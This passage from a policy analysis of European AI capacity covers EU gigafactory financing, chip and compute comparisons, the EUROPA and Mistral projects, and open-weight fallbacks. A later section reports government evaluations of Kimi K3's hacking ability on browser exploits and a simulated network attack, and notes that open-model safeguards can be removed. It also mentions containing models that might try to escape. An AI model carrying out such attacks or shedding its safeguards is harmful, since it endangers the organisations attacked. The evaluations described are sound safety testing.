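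In each phase the EU pays at most 17% of the cost of the site's computing infrastructure, and never more than the amounts in the table. If the first chips and servers at a medium site cost €500 million, the EU could pay up to €85 million. If they cost €800 million, 17% would be €136 million, but the EU could pay no more than the €100 million ceiling. One or more states must pay at least as much as the EU.

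The money buys governments managed services as well as bare chips. At a medium site, half of the initial hours would go to platforms where developers build and adapt models, and half to ready-made services such as a hosted language model. Large sites would start with 60% for platforms and 40% for ready-made services. The ready-made services are meant mainly for public bodies and small firms, so the Frankfurt hospital could use one to draft discharge letters without employing AI engineers.

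Suppose an H100-equivalent chip costs €2 an hour. A large site would receive €400 million from the EU and national governments in the first phase. That would buy 200 million chip-hours, enough to use 4,600 chips day and night for five years, or about 11% of the 40,000 chips the site must have at opening. At a medium site, €200 million would pay for 2,300 chips, or 9% of the required number. Across all seven sites, the public share would be about 23,000 chips, slightly fewer than JUPITER's 24,000. The money would buy more at a lower price, but ready-made services will probably cost more than €2 an hour.

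Governments could also use their hours in bursts. An 11% share would give them a whole large site for six weeks a year, which would be more useful for training a model than 4,600 chips all year. But the operator only has to make its best efforts to free up that much capacity at once.

The main financial risk for governments is a fall in prices. Bidders quote prices for the whole contract, and AI chips lose value quickly. The second-phase price for the same performance cannot exceed the original price, which protects governments against an increase. But if the market price halved by 2030, they could be paying twice as much as a new customer, and they would own no chips when the contract ended.

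### What is in the €30 billion?

The EU's share is up to €500 million for each of four medium sites and up to €1 billion for each of three large ones, for a total of up to €5 billion. Matching money from national governments brings the public total to as much as €10 billion, and the Commission expects at least another €20 billion from private investors.

So far, the EU has committed only the first-phase money, as Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out. That is €400 million for the medium sites and €600 million for the large ones. The other €4 billion depends on an EU budget that governments have yet to agree on. Even with matching national money, the first phase is smaller than the €2.6 billion investment in AI factories.

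Adding €10 billion of public money to €20 billion of private money is also misleading, because the private money pays for building the sites, while the public money is revenue that arrives after they open. EuroHPC estimates that each site needs at least €4–5 billion, or €28–35 billion for all seven, which the consortia have to finance themselves. The 17% rule implies a similar sum, since they would have to spend at least €29 billion on computing infrastructure to receive the EU's full €5 billion. Whether the gigafactories reach full size will therefore depend more on banks and shareholders than on the Commission.

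### Seven European sites and one in Memphis

The minimums for the seven gigafactories at full size add up to 600,000 chips. In 2025 Elon Musk said that a single American site, Colossus 2, which his company xAI was building in Memphis, would start with 550,000.

The two figures use different units, so the real gap is wider. Musk was counting Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, each of which does about two and a half times as much training work as an H100. His 550,000 chips are equivalent to nearly 1.4 million H100s, more than twice the European total. The gigafactories could meet all seven minimums with about 240,000 chips of the kind used in Memphis.

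Europe would also be several years behind xAI, which switched on the first Colossus data center in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *EU readies $30 billion investment in gigawatt AI data centers* reports that the first Colossus drew about 150 megawatts with 100,000 H100s. A large gigafactory needs the same power and chip capacity at full size, which it would probably reach in 2029 or later.

Chip counts also leave out how the chips are connected. A developer training one very large model wants its chips close together on a fast network, so half a million chips in one place are more useful to it than the same number spread over seven countries. Location matters much less for inference, since hospitals in Frankfurt and Lisbon can use different sites.

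However, sites can exceed the minimums. EuroHPC awards points for additional chips, and AION has set a long-term goal of 288,000 H100-equivalents, almost four times the minimum for a medium site. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the seven sites together would more than double the EU's AI computing power. Doubling it would cut the American lead from about sixteenfold to about eightfold if the United States built nothing in the meantime.

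### American chips and American tenants

EuroHPC wants the sites' core infrastructure to be "immune from extraterritorial interferences". A company under European control must lead each consortium, qualified staff must run critical operations from inside the EU, and operational data must stay there. A public body, with members from the Commission and the governments that pay, must approve any substantial change of ownership, so an American company could not buy a site after it opened without that approval.

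Most of the chips, however, will almost certainly be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of preliminary slides for bidders, would require consortia that buy American chips to guarantee compliance with any US restrictions on how the chips are used. The consortia would then have to enforce part of American law at sites that are supposed to be immune from it.

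The US switched off Fable 5 with one letter to its developer, but it could not switch off installed chips that way. It could still hold back spare parts, software updates and the chips needed for expansion. A large site that opens with 40,000 H100-equivalents needs another 60,000 to reach full size. EuroHPC encourages consortia to consider European chips for this second phase but does not require them. It does expect a software stack under European control within four years of opening, or by around 2032.

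The tender also lets hyperscalers be "anchor customers", large tenants whose long contracts make a site easier to finance. The services they run there "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Operators must still screen their end users, and a consortium that starts with a few big tenants must plan how to bring in more European customers.

Open Future objects that the companies with enough demand to fill such sites probably include the ones whose dominance the policy is meant to reduce. My estimate of the public share supports this, because an operator that sells a tenth of its capacity to governments has to sell the rest to other customers. If Microsoft rented 60% of a site for five years, European customers could take it over afterwards, but the chips would be old by then.

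### Will European computing be too expensive?

A large site running at 150 megawatts would use 1.3 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Alexandre (2026) reports in *La gigafactoria d’IA de Móra la Nova consumirà l’electricitat de 180.000 llars* that the Móra la Nova site would use as much electricity as 180,000 homes, and that environmental groups and a trade union have formed a campaign to stop it.

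Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that companies in the EU paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. If the difference is €50 per megawatt-hour, a large site would pay €66 million more a year than an American rival. That is a third of what the site would receive each year if the EU spread the maximum €1 billion over five years.

For most users, the effect is much smaller. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, the extra cost is 7.5 cents an hour, or less than 4% of a €2 hourly price. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so the effect would be smaller still. It would hardly matter to the hospital in Frankfurt, though it might influence a hyperscaler's choice between Spain and Texas.

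### Will anyone rent the chips?

The first stage of Deutsche Telekom's AI data centre in Munich opened in February and is already full. Its customers include Siemens and Daimler Truck. The company is spending almost €250 million, without state money, to double the site to 20 megawatts, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. But Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, has set conditions for bidding to build a gigafactory because he thinks the tender promises too little use of it.

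These positions are compatible because Telekom can expand Munich in small steps as customers sign up, while the winner of a gigafactory contract has to install tens of thousands of chips by a fixed date. The Munich expansion adds roughly 10 megawatts to a site that already has a queue of customers, whereas a large gigafactory must eventually provide 150 megawatts.

Open Future also questions what kind of computing Europe will need. A site designed to train very large models is a good investment if European companies train such models, but if they mostly adapt small ones for factories and hospitals, they may get more from several modest data centres near their customers.

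If demand is strong, companies may build data centres without public money. The Schwarz Group plans to invest about €5.6 billion by 2033 in a 240-megawatt data centre in north-eastern Germany, according to mobiFlip's *Deutschland bekommt ein neues KI-Rechenzentrum für 5,6 Milliarden Euro* (2026). Its power would be twice the minimum for a medium gigafactory. Some of the public money could therefore fund capacity that companies would have built anyway, although they probably would not have guaranteed hours for researchers and public bodies.

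### The case for building anyway

Guaranteed hours would be most valuable in another cut-off. A gigafactory could not have kept Fable 5 running in June, but it could have run an open-weight or European model for a hospital or power company that had prepared to switch. Without computing capacity under European control, customers switching models would have to ask the same hyperscalers as everyone else.

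The sites could also run safety filters to replace the server-side ones that a hospital loses when it switches to an open-weight model. EuroHPC lists safety guardrails and auditing tools among the ready-made services that gigafactories can offer, so one expert team could maintain filters for hundreds of hospitals. This would give European authorities some control over safeguards when a model is in use, but none over how its developer trained it.

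The public sums at risk are fairly small, too. The EU has committed €1 billion over five years, or €200 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of what the EU spends on American proprietary IT. Governments do not pay for computing time at a site that never opens, and if a site opens but attracts too few private customers, its owners bear most of the loss.

To insure against a cut-off, governments need computing hours they can redirect at short notice, and hospitals need models they have already tested on the site. Neither requires the largest possible sites. EuroHPC asks operators to make their best efforts to accommodate exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large model. A firm right to move public computing hours to essential services in an emergency would cost far less than another 25,000 chips.

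## Could Europe train a frontier model of its own?

Europe could afford to train one frontier model. Training another every year would be much harder, because each generation costs several times as much as the last, and the European projects that have begun training use only a few per cent of the leaders' computing power. A European developer would make access more secure, but its effect on safeguards is harder to predict, since governments with a national AI company to protect have pushed for weaker rules.

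### What a frontier model takes

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest published estimate of training compute. Our World in Data, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, 94 times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate, so other developers may have used more.

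An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that, or 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, training GPT-6 Astra would have taken about 650 million chip-hours. These would cost €1.3 billion at €2 an hour, the price assumed earlier for the gigafactories. JUPITER would need three years to do the same training, while Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, could do it in under three weeks.

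Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year, because each unit of computing has become cheaper. If costs kept growing at that rate, the successors to a €1.3 billion training run in 2026 would cost €4.6 billion in 2027 and €16 billion in 2028.

The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Developers first test many ideas on smaller models, and in 2024 these experiments used most of OpenAI's research computing, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, including computing to serve its customers. A European budget covering only a run like Astra's would be about 3% of that amount.

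Catching up was much cheaper a few years ago. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In September 2025 France's Mistral raised €1.7 billion, mostly from the chip-machine maker ASML. That would cover four years of computing at Anthropic's 2023 rate, but less than three weeks at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

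Investors must also tolerate large losses. Epoch AI notes that in December 2025 Anthropic's own "optimistic" projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. Building its own data centres would cost a developer about $38 billion up front per gigawatt. Five one-gigawatt sites would cost $190 billion, which helps explain why the Commission thinks a European frontier effort would cost hundreds of billions of euros.

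Europe is better supplied with people, at least on paper. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a French researcher who has worked for Google in California for ten years. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen 89% since 2017. This helps Europe keep people but doesn't bring back those who left. Pay is also an obstacle. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million.

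Data is a smaller problem, because most of what developers train on is public. Martinet and colleagues suggest that countries pool specialised data and share the cost of cleaning and labelling it. The Frankfurt hospital, for example, has thousands of discharge letters in good medical German, though it would have to protect its patients' privacy before anyone could train on the letters. Europe lacks the data that comes from having customers. Hundreds of millions of people show OpenAI every day where its models fail, while Mistral has far fewer users to learn from.

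Training a frontier model also takes practical know-how, much of which nobody writes down. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A team has to find the broken part, restart from a saved copy and notice if the model has stopped learning without showing an error. These skills go out of date as the chips and the size of the runs change, and teams break up when there is no next run to work on. Europe has lost skills this way in nuclear construction. The reactor at Flamanville in France, started after a long gap in reactor building, took 17 years to build. An AI project that trained one model and then waited three years for new funding would probably lose much of what it had learned.

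### Mistral's Large 4

Mistral is the only European company that trains general-purpose models near this scale. In October 2026 it released Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained it from scratch in roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. If each chip does the work of two and a half H100s, the training took 14.4 million H100-hours, or about 2 × 10^25 operations. GPT-6 Astra took about 45 times as many.

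Large 4 is a "mixture of experts". It sends each piece of text through a few specialised parts of the network, so only 49 billion of its parameters are active at a time. This makes a huge model affordable to train and run. It also makes the total number of parameters a poor guide to how much computation went into training.

Large 4 performs well for its cost. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's changes, Mistral reports a score of 19.7%, just ahead of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 19.3%. The closed American models are far ahead. Anthropic reported 49.1% on the same test for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. In blind comparisons of coding answers, graders preferred Large 4 to three leading Chinese open models but chose Claude Opus 5.5 over it 78% of the time.

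Coding is Large 4's strength, so these scores make it look stronger than it is overall. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, reports that Large 4 came tenth of 23 models on the broader Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Mistral says it is the best open-weight model from the West but trails the leading Chinese ones. It scored 51% on a cybersecurity index, which is respectable but below two Chinese models. Maier also points out that some closed models score near zero on one of the cyber tests because they refuse the task, so the test partly measures caution.

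Mistral's progress after the preview shows how much skill can add to a fixed amount of hardware. In about three weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, Large 4's score on a test of command-line work rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral says these gains show no sign of levelling off, though it has a commercial interest in that forecast. Still, 13 points in three weeks is a large improvement, and it suggests that a European team can learn the newest part of model training.

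### How much computing does EUROPA get?

In February 2026 the Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a model with computing capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters. A private company had to lead each bid, and applicants needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*. The competition would have one winner, whereas four start-ups had shared €1 million and 8 million hours of computing in an earlier one, as LUMI, one of the EU's supercomputing centres, reported at the time.

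The Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn in partnership with Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, on 19 June, a week after the American order against Anthropic. *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (European Commission, 2026) promises an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages that will perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities". 葉 (2026) reports in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* that the model should have about 500 billion parameters and appear in 2027. Marchandon reports in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year* that Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, had promised it within a year of winning.

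The prize is computing time, up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's overall capacity for one year, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) and EuroHPC JU (2026). To convert that into training operations, we assume that all EuroHPC's machines together do the AI work of 50,000 H100s, about twice as much as JUPITER alone.

1. A 2.5% share of 50,000 chips is 1,250 chips.
2. Running day and night for a year, they provide 11 million chip-hours.
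3. At 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, that is 1.6 × 10^25 operations.

| Training run | Operations | Cost at €2 per H100-hour | Size relative to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROPA, using its whole award | 1.6 × 10^25 | €22 million | 1/60 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | €29 million | 1/45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | €1.3 billion | 1 |

The assumption about EuroHPC's size affects the estimate but doesn't change the conclusion. If its capacity were 100,000 H100s, the gap would still be thirtyfold. Even if the Commission gave Domyn every EuroHPC chip for a year, the total compute would be two-thirds of Astra's. An older award provides a rough check. Fraunhofer IAIS (2024) announced that it had received 8.8 million H100-hours from EuroHPC for a family of European language models. EUROPA's prize is probably somewhat larger, but the frontier has advanced considerably since then.

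Domyn will also need some of its hours for experiments. In 2025 it received 5 million node-hours on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo to develop a small model, according to EuroHPC JU's *Domyn Edge*. Each node has four of Nvidia's older A100 chips, so at 40% efficiency the award was worth about 9 × 10^24 operations. The finished model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that takes 3 × 10^23 operations, or between 3% and 4% of the award. Domyn may not have used all its hours, and small models rarely run at full efficiency. But if it did use them all, nearly all of them went to work other than one clean training run, and a similar split would leave EUROPA too little compute for its final training run.

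EUROPA could still be a good use of €22 million. Methods have improved so much that a model trained in 2027 should be far more capable than one that used the same computing in 2023. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that prices for a given level of AI performance are falling faster than for any other transformative technology. A hospital in Tallinn or Valletta might also prefer a model trained carefully in Estonian or Maltese. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, oversold EUROPA when she said it would show that Europe "can match the best", because nobody should expect that from a sixtieth of the computing.

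Sharka acknowledges two obstacles, raising more investment and persuading European companies to use a European model. Supercomputers help less with the second. A hospital in Frankfurt that can buy a better model from California has little reason to be EUROPA's first customer, unless a law or the loss of access to the American model gives it one.

### Bets on new methods

Germany has chosen not to compete on scale. Its federal agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, is instead running a €125 million competition for teams that explore new kinds of model and cheaper ways to train them. Under the plan described in Kooperation international's *European Sovereignty in AI*, SPRIND would fund ten teams for 24 months from July 2026. In autumn 2028, up to three winners would go on, each in a position to raise €1 billion from investors.

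An even split would give each team €12.5 million over two years. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 works out to more than that every three hours. So SPRIND is right that a German agency should not spend this money on a smaller copy of GPT-6 Astra. It is sensible for such an agency to make a cheap bet with a small chance of a large payoff.

A European lab that made a breakthrough would find it hard to keep its lead. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017, but OpenAI, then a much smaller organisation, gained more from it. That is encouraging for a small lab that spots a good idea early, but it also shows how easily an inventor can lose its lead. If one of SPRIND's teams finds a way to train models for a tenth of the cost, the American companies will try to copy it within months and run it on a hundred times as many chips.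 The winner's €1 billion would pay for about a sixteenth of a frontier run in 2028 if costs keep rising at the recent rate, so the team would need a method that was both very efficient and hard to imitate.

France, Germany and the Commission have a larger plan, separate from the Grand Challenge, called the Frontier AI Initiative. It was due to start in the first quarter of 2026 as a non-profit with public and private partners. Its sponsors promised to make it the world's best-funded non-profit in frontier AI. *Frontier AI initiative*, a paper by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that supports the plan, gives no budget. The promise gives little idea of the amount, because hardly any non-profits train frontier models.

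The initiative would try to make AI more reliable as well as more capable, and would hand its best projects to companies once private investors were ready to fund them. CFG argues that a non-profit can take risks that commercial labs avoid, because it isn't under pressure to "release or perish". That is plausible in the first years, but governments would fund the organisation to catch up with the United States, and a minister who has spent billions on it will want a product before the next election.

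### CERN or Airbus?

A single European country would struggle to pay for all this, so several groups of researchers propose a joint project. Martinet and colleagues, who come from countries including Canada, Britain, South Korea and India, call the possible participants "bridge powers", a group that includes EU members. They think these countries could probably produce frontier models within the next few years if they combined their existing and planned computing, though keeping up afterwards would take significantly more investment. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend pooling resources at regional level.

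The EU could afford to train a frontier model. If experiments and staff cost three times as much as the final run, a project the size of GPT-6 Astra would cost about €5 billion, less than 0.03% of the EU's yearly economic output. Getting enough chips would be harder. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had the least computing power of the five American developers that Epoch AI tracks, and it used about 615,000 H100-equivalents. All seven planned gigafactories together need only 600,000 to meet their minimum at full size, and they will not reach it before about 2029.

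CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is the favourite precedent for a joint European project. Its 25 member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, and researchers of more than 100 nationalities work there. Its whole budget is a little over €1 billion a year, less than the estimated rental cost of one Astra-sized run, and its members have kept paying for decades. But CERN had more time than an AI project would. Its members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008, and they had no commercial competitors, whereas AI companies release better models every few months. CERN also publishes its findings, but an AI project could not publish a model that is good at hacking. CFG praises CERN's mixed teams but also wants the initiative to guard its research against espionage, which is harder when more nationalities and institutions share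 the work.

Airbus is closer to what Europe needs, because it had to sell its products. France and Germany founded it in 1970, lent it money on generous terms and put up with years of losses. In 2003 it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. Each partner country expected factories in return, and spreading the work this way sometimes caused serious problems. Engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse used incompatible versions of their design software for the A380, so the wiring did not fit and deliveries slipped by about two years. The US also fought Airbus's subsidies at the World Trade Organization for 17 years.

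A two-year delay hurt Airbus, but the company survived because an airliner sells for decades. A frontier model that arrived two years late would have lost its purpose, because at the recent growth rate the leaders' training runs would by then be 25 times larger. A joint AI project could therefore copy Airbus's long-term financing but not its division of work. It would need one main site, one director with the power to end failing projects, and funding that does not depend on yearly talks among finance ministers. CFG similarly warns against government by consensus. Countries that pay for a project usually want a say in where it spends the money, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the €5 billion.

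A European project to train a frontier model would still buy its chips from Nvidia, and Washington could delay the shipments. But if the project succeeded, it would have weights that no American official could withdraw, and engineers who could train the next model.

### Would a European developer make the rules stronger?

Martinet and colleagues expect a joint project to give its members more influence in global AI governance, but the best-documented case of a European AI company affecting European rules suggests the opposite.

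In November 2023 the European Parliament and national governments were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the usual term then for general-purpose models. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. The dispute nearly prevented the law from being adopted. The compromise reached in December kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for models with systemic risk.

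The concessions that the three governments sought would have helped OpenAI and Google as much as Mistral. Europe came close to giving up its main legal power over American developers to protect two companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both changed course within a year. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the Parliament who had heard it argue for European independence. In September Aleph Alpha turned away from building large language models.

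The case is limited evidence. Italy had no comparable developer and signed the paper anyway, so a general fear of overregulation must have played some part. American companies were lobbying too. Mistral also hasn't consistently opposed the Act. In July 2025 its chief executive joined dozens of other business leaders in asking for a two-year pause of the Act, but the company agreed that same month to sign the whole Code of Practice. Still, a government that had put €5 billion into a developer would have a much stronger motive to shield it than France had in 2023.

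The Commission may soon face a small version of this conflict. If EUROPA used its whole award on one training run, it would pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations and lose the open-source exemption. The AI Office would then supervise a model that the Commission itself had selected, supplied with computing and publicly praised. If Domyn spent half its computing hours on experiments, the model would fall just below the threshold and the presumption of systemic risk would not apply.

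One argument for a European lab is the expertise it would give regulators. If a developer says a containment measure would delay training by six months, someone who has run a cluster can judge that claim more easily than a regulator who has never trained a model. The AI Office needs people with that experience, and they are more likely to join it from a lab in Paris than from one in San Francisco. Britain has recruited good testers without a national champion, though its officials have a large lab nearby in Google DeepMind.

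European developers may also give authorities earlier access to their models. Franzen reports that Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before it published Large 4's weights. ENISA waited three months for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The comparison is a little unfair, because Mythos 5 is a more dangerous model and Washington had a say in who received it. But Washington's role is also part of the case for a European model, since no foreign government could have kept ENISA away from Large 4.

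A European model would also make the AI Office's threat to withdraw an American one more believable, because hospitals would have something to switch to. It would not have to beat Claude to do this. Large 4 already gives the Office a little more room to act, because it would be a tolerable replacement for drafting discharge letters, though a poor one for the hardest programming work.

The Commission could get some of the expertise without waiting for a European frontier model. In return for EUROPA's computing hours, it could ask Domyn to let the AI Office's staff test unfinished versions, watch how the team contains them, and record how much time each safeguard takes and how much it reduces performance. The model would have a sixtieth of Astra's training and might never try to escape containment, but the staff would still learn how a training run works from the inside. They could use that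 knowledge when OpenAI or Anthropic says a safeguard is impractical.

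## Can open-weight models replace access to the frontier?

Open-weight models can replace access to the frontier for most routine work. A hospital or ministry that has downloaded a good one can keep using it whatever a foreign government decides. But the best open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, and they are much weaker on the hardest tasks, which matters for cyber defence and research. Safeguards on open models are also harder to enforce, because anyone who downloads a model can remove them.

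### Running a copy locally

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of which are active at a time. Its smallest official version is a 626-gigabyte file. The Frankfurt hospital's technicians would copy the file to their own disks, load it into the memory of a server with eight high-end chips, and start a program that passes doctors' requests to the model. After the download, they would not need Amazon's permission or an internet connection to run it. According to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), Amazon designed Ergo to run best on its own chips, so it may be harder to run on other companies' chips at first.

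Amazon could not change or retire the local copy either, so the assistant would behave the same way until the hospital chose to replace it.

The drawback is cost. *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026) reports that an eight-chip server sells for $400,000 to $500,000. Spread over five years, a $450,000 server costs $90,000 a year before electricity and staff. Amazon also rents out Ergo on its cloud for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. If the hospital wrote 40,000 discharge letters a year, each using 10,000 tokens of records and 1,000 tokens of output, it would pay Amazon about $520 a year.

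A single hospital that bought a server for this alone would pay over 170 times as much, and the server would be idle most of the day. Sharing the server with other hospitals would greatly reduce the difference. Gupta cites a test in which running Ergo privately cost about twice Amazon's price, a ratio that is only possible on a busy server.

### A layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states protect themselves by negotiating guarantees of access to closed models, running other models on computers they control, sharing facilities with their neighbours, training specialists and keeping up basic cyber security. The table gives their rough cost estimates for the parts that a state with little AI capability of its own could buy.

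| What the state buys | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Computing sites that run open-weight or licensed models for essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of a foreign model |
| Control over data and the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by the world market |
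| Specialists who can test and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use a model |

The first estimate looks reasonable. A budget of $100 million would buy about 220 of the servers that can run Ergo, though some of the money would have to go on buildings and power. China's Kimi K3 is larger, and its developer, Moonshot AI, recommends at least 64 linked chips. At the same price per chip, 64 would cost $3.2 million to $4 million, which a region could afford much more easily than a hospital could.

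Woodward and Rogoyski also want organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, plus an open-weight fallback. For a German hospital, using a second supplier from a different producer state would mean sending patient records to a Chinese company. If the hospital instead ran a Chinese open-weight model in Frankfurt, the records would stay in the building.

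The most practical advice is to store an open-weight model's weights locally and regularly practise switching to them. A hospital that plans to download a model after losing access may find that the download site is closed too. It may also find that its software does not work with the new model, or that the model confuses two drug names.

### How many months behind?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the closed frontier since January, on an index that combines many tests. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag in cyber security.

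A model that is only months behind the frontier can still be much less capable. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and its rivals, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro from October.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Mistral Large 4 (open) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval-AA) | 89.0 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 84.4 |
| Coding (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
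| Science (Terminal-Bench Science) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 70.2 |
| Very long tasks (Amazon's own) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 72.6 |

On very long tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model from April that scored 7.3. Kimi was therefore only one generation behind the closed models, but Fable 5.2, from the newest generation, scored more than five times as high.

Public tests may also overstate how good open models are. Kimi beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the public coding test, by 77.9 to 71.3. But it lost to Opus by 58.6 to 85.3 on software tasks from Amazon's own business, which Amazon kept out of the training data for its own model, Ergo. Amazon has an interest in making Ergo look good, and its private tasks may suit Ergo, but that would not explain why Opus did so much better than Kimi.

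The results for professional work are weak evidence, although they look encouraging for the hospital. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 78.7 on the professional-work test despite scoring below 5 on every coding test, so the test hardly separates strong models from weak ones. The hospital would learn more by having two models write letters from 200 of its old patient files and asking doctors to compare them.

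### What the Kimi tests found

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking.

In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best closed models took full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The other test was an attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed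 models did so six and seven times.

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders and was built with a route for the attacker, so success there does not mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run bank.

The testers also ran the closed models without their outer safeguards. A criminal with an ordinary account would face those safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal, the open model may therefore be closer to the closed models than the scores suggest, or even more useful than they are.

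Open models have since improved. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the newer Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so five months after the US order cut off Mythos 5, anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability. AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has stayed broadly the same, because the best closed models have improved too.

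### What €1 million buys a year later

The lowest cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

Suppose a group of hospitals pays 10 cents for each patient file a model summarises, so €1 million buys 10 million summaries. If the price falls at the average rate, a summary of the same quality will cost about 0.8 cents a year later. The hospitals could then buy 130 million summaries for €1 million, or 10 million for about €77,000.

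How fast prices fall depends on how new the ability is. They fall 75-fold a year when models first reach a given test score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If summarising files is an older skill, 10 million summaries that cost €1 million would cost about €213,000 a year later. Tests of mathematics and chess may also be a poor guide to medical work.

These savings mostly come from newer models and chips, so a hospital that kept the same model on the same server for a year would hardly benefit. It would have to switch to a newer model that needed less computing power for the same work. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year, so the hospital might eventually need only one modest machine for its letters. But this depends on companies continuing to publish good small models.

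Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that closed models are getting cheaper too, which he thinks makes open models less of a threat to them. He is right that falling prices do not favour open models in particular. Roodman and Bye's main example compares two closed OpenAI models, and the newer one reached the same science score at 1/725 of the price. But a buyer worried about a cut-off only needs a fallback it can afford to keep, even if the closed model is cheaper.

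### When a few months matter

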